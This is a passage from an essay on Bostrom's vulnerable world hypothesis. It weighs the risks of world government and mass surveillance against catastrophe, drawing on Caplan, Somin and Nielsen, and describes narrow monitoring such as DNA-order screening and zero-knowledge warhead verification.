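Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He offers these figures as guesses that make disagreement clearer. They imply that he gives a single world government at most a 20 per cent chance of arising, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is already 5 per cent.

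If these guesses are right, a world government would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of a very long tyranny. If such a tyranny were as bad as the devastation of civilisation, and world government prevented devastation completely, it would be worth the risk only if the chance of devastation were otherwise above about 25 per cent. If the tyranny were twice as bad, that chance would have to be above about 50 per cent. World government would be worth the risk in both cases if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because devastation would then be extremely likely, but in neither case if the chance of devastation is 10 per cent.

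Several writers think a permanent world tyranny is less likely than this. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, notes that a regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* asks how oppression could survive for more than a hundred generations when chance and unsuitable marriages usually ruin a ruling family's plans within a few. Someone replied that a government might use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has ever ruled the whole world.

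Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and the danger was that it might become totalitarian later, when no free country remained outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a lead for long enough to do this.

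### One government for everybody

A single government is also a single point of failure. Suppose that every government has a 5 per cent chance each century of becoming a tyranny that can't reform itself. On average, 5 per cent of humanity will fall under such a tyranny whether the world has one government or twenty of equal size. But with one government, there is a 5 per cent chance that everybody will live under tyranny. With twenty that fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is practically nil, so the victims of one tyranny would have somewhere to flee to and an example of something better.

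The legal scholar Ilya Somin emphasises this possibility of escape. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* sets out his view that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government's policies. He also thinks that voters, who already know little about what national governments do, would know even less about a global one. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin guessed that the probability of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent even if a world government existed. He still thought the consequences so terrible that a much smaller risk should make people hesitate.

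Tyrannies are also bad at noticing their own mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed about 30 million people. Caplan attributes this partly to the fact that anyone who warns of a disaster in such a country sounds disloyal. In a totalitarian world, people could keep quiet about a dangerous experiment or a flaw in an AI system for the same reason, and no foreign scientist would be free to mention it.

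Caplan warns against pushing this too far. Stalin's government developed nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them its top priority. A tyranny may deal quite effectively with dangers its ruler takes seriously, so its people would depend on his judgement about which dangers are real.

Surveillance could silence people even under a decent government. Bostrom thinks people may become bland and careful if everything they say is on record, and those with unpopular beliefs may lose the protection of anonymity. Many opinions that are now common were once scandalous. Freedom tags in the Europe of 1500 would have made heretics easy to find, and might have kept the people who later argued for toleration from meeting one another.

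Governments that can't cooperate are dangerous too, since individuals can't stop a pandemic or an arms race by emigrating. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophic risks have a libertarian bias, and reminded them that both anarchy and government carry risks.

But global governance doesn't require a global government. The members of the Montreal Protocol have kept their own parliaments, armies and police. Caplan worries that such agreements could gradually grow into a world state, and points out how improbable the European Union would have seemed in 1945. Britain left the Union in 2020, however. A treaty that covers one danger, and that members can leave after giving notice, seems much less likely to end in tyranny. But it may fail when it matters most, because a state can leave just as it begins to plan an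 attack.

### What Bostrom concedes

Journalists and critics have sometimes presented Bostrom as an advocate of mass surveillance. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he argues that it "will be necessary" to stop a technology from destroying humanity. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical reply, described his plan as a solution to every such danger until a commenter pointed out that this was wrong.

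He makes a conditional claim that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many possible vulnerabilities. He calls this "a considerable reason" in favour of them, and one that most debates about privacy ignore. He grants that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He also grants that a world government might end political progress if the wrong ideology captured it, and that it might be sluggish, remote from the people it governed, and less legitimate in their eyes.

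He says almost nothing about how strong these objections are, because he thinks they are already well known, and he reaches no overall verdict. A reader can therefore accept the whole paper and still oppose the Panopticon. The paper also allows for some grim solutions. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

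His practical advice is much milder. He recommends starting with the fields where a catastrophic invention seems most likely. This would mean tracking important biological materials and equipment, vetting the staff of certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and might work only for a time.

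### Monitoring that limits the monitor

Nielsen wonders whether people could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", and by "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, because this means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

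Nielsen has not proposed a design. The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can buy another phone. The same records would be much more dangerous if a secret police force held them. But existing systems with a narrower purpose show that an inspector can sometimes check for one dangerous thing without learning much else.

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Both the orders and the list need to be kept secret, because an order may be commercially valuable and the list could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system, protects both. The company's software cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each one mathematically. Several servers, each holding only part of a secret key, then transform the pieces so that the system can compare them with a list transformed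 in the same way. The system reports any match, and no single server can read the order. Its developers have shown that it works on real orders by using it on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China.

Nobody has shown that screening DNA orders would stop a determined attacker. Many countries do not require it, and some companies do it badly. When a group led by Kevin Esvelt tested the industry with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can avoid screening unless the machine also screens what it makes.

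Narrow monitoring also produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers a year order DNA from dangerous organisms, and one of them intends to kill people. A check that wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the harmless customers would stop about ten of them for each attacker, compared with a thousand under broader monitoring. Those ten would have to explain their research, which is a much smaller harm than imprisonment.

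Weapons inspectors face a similar problem, because a state will not show a rival how its warheads work. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' exact shape. The inspections worked for years, but they depended on both governments allowing them. The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

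If warheads were dismantled under a treaty, inspectors would also need to know that each one was real. Researchers at Princeton have developed a test that could confirm this without revealing the design. Neutrons pass through the warhead and leave marks in a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly adds marks to each detector, so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total and a fake would make the totals uneven. When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only a uniform result, so she learns nothing about what is inside.

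The owner might try to cheat by adding marks that suit the fake, so he has to prepare two sets of detectors. The inspector randomly picks which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a warhead she already trusts. A cheat would escape detection half the time in one test, but less than once in a thousand times over ten tests. The researchers have made the method work on metal cubes, but no treaty uses it on real warheads, and it can't find a warhead that a government has hidden elsewhere.

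Both methods check for something distinctive, such as a stretch of viral DNA or several kilograms of plutonium. They would not work against Bostrom's easy nukes, whose ingredients are in every house. To detect that kind of weapon, a monitor would have to understand what people were doing with ordinary objects, which would mean watching nearly everything they did. Structured transparency might limit who could look at the recordings and for what purpose, but at that scale it is still only a proposal.
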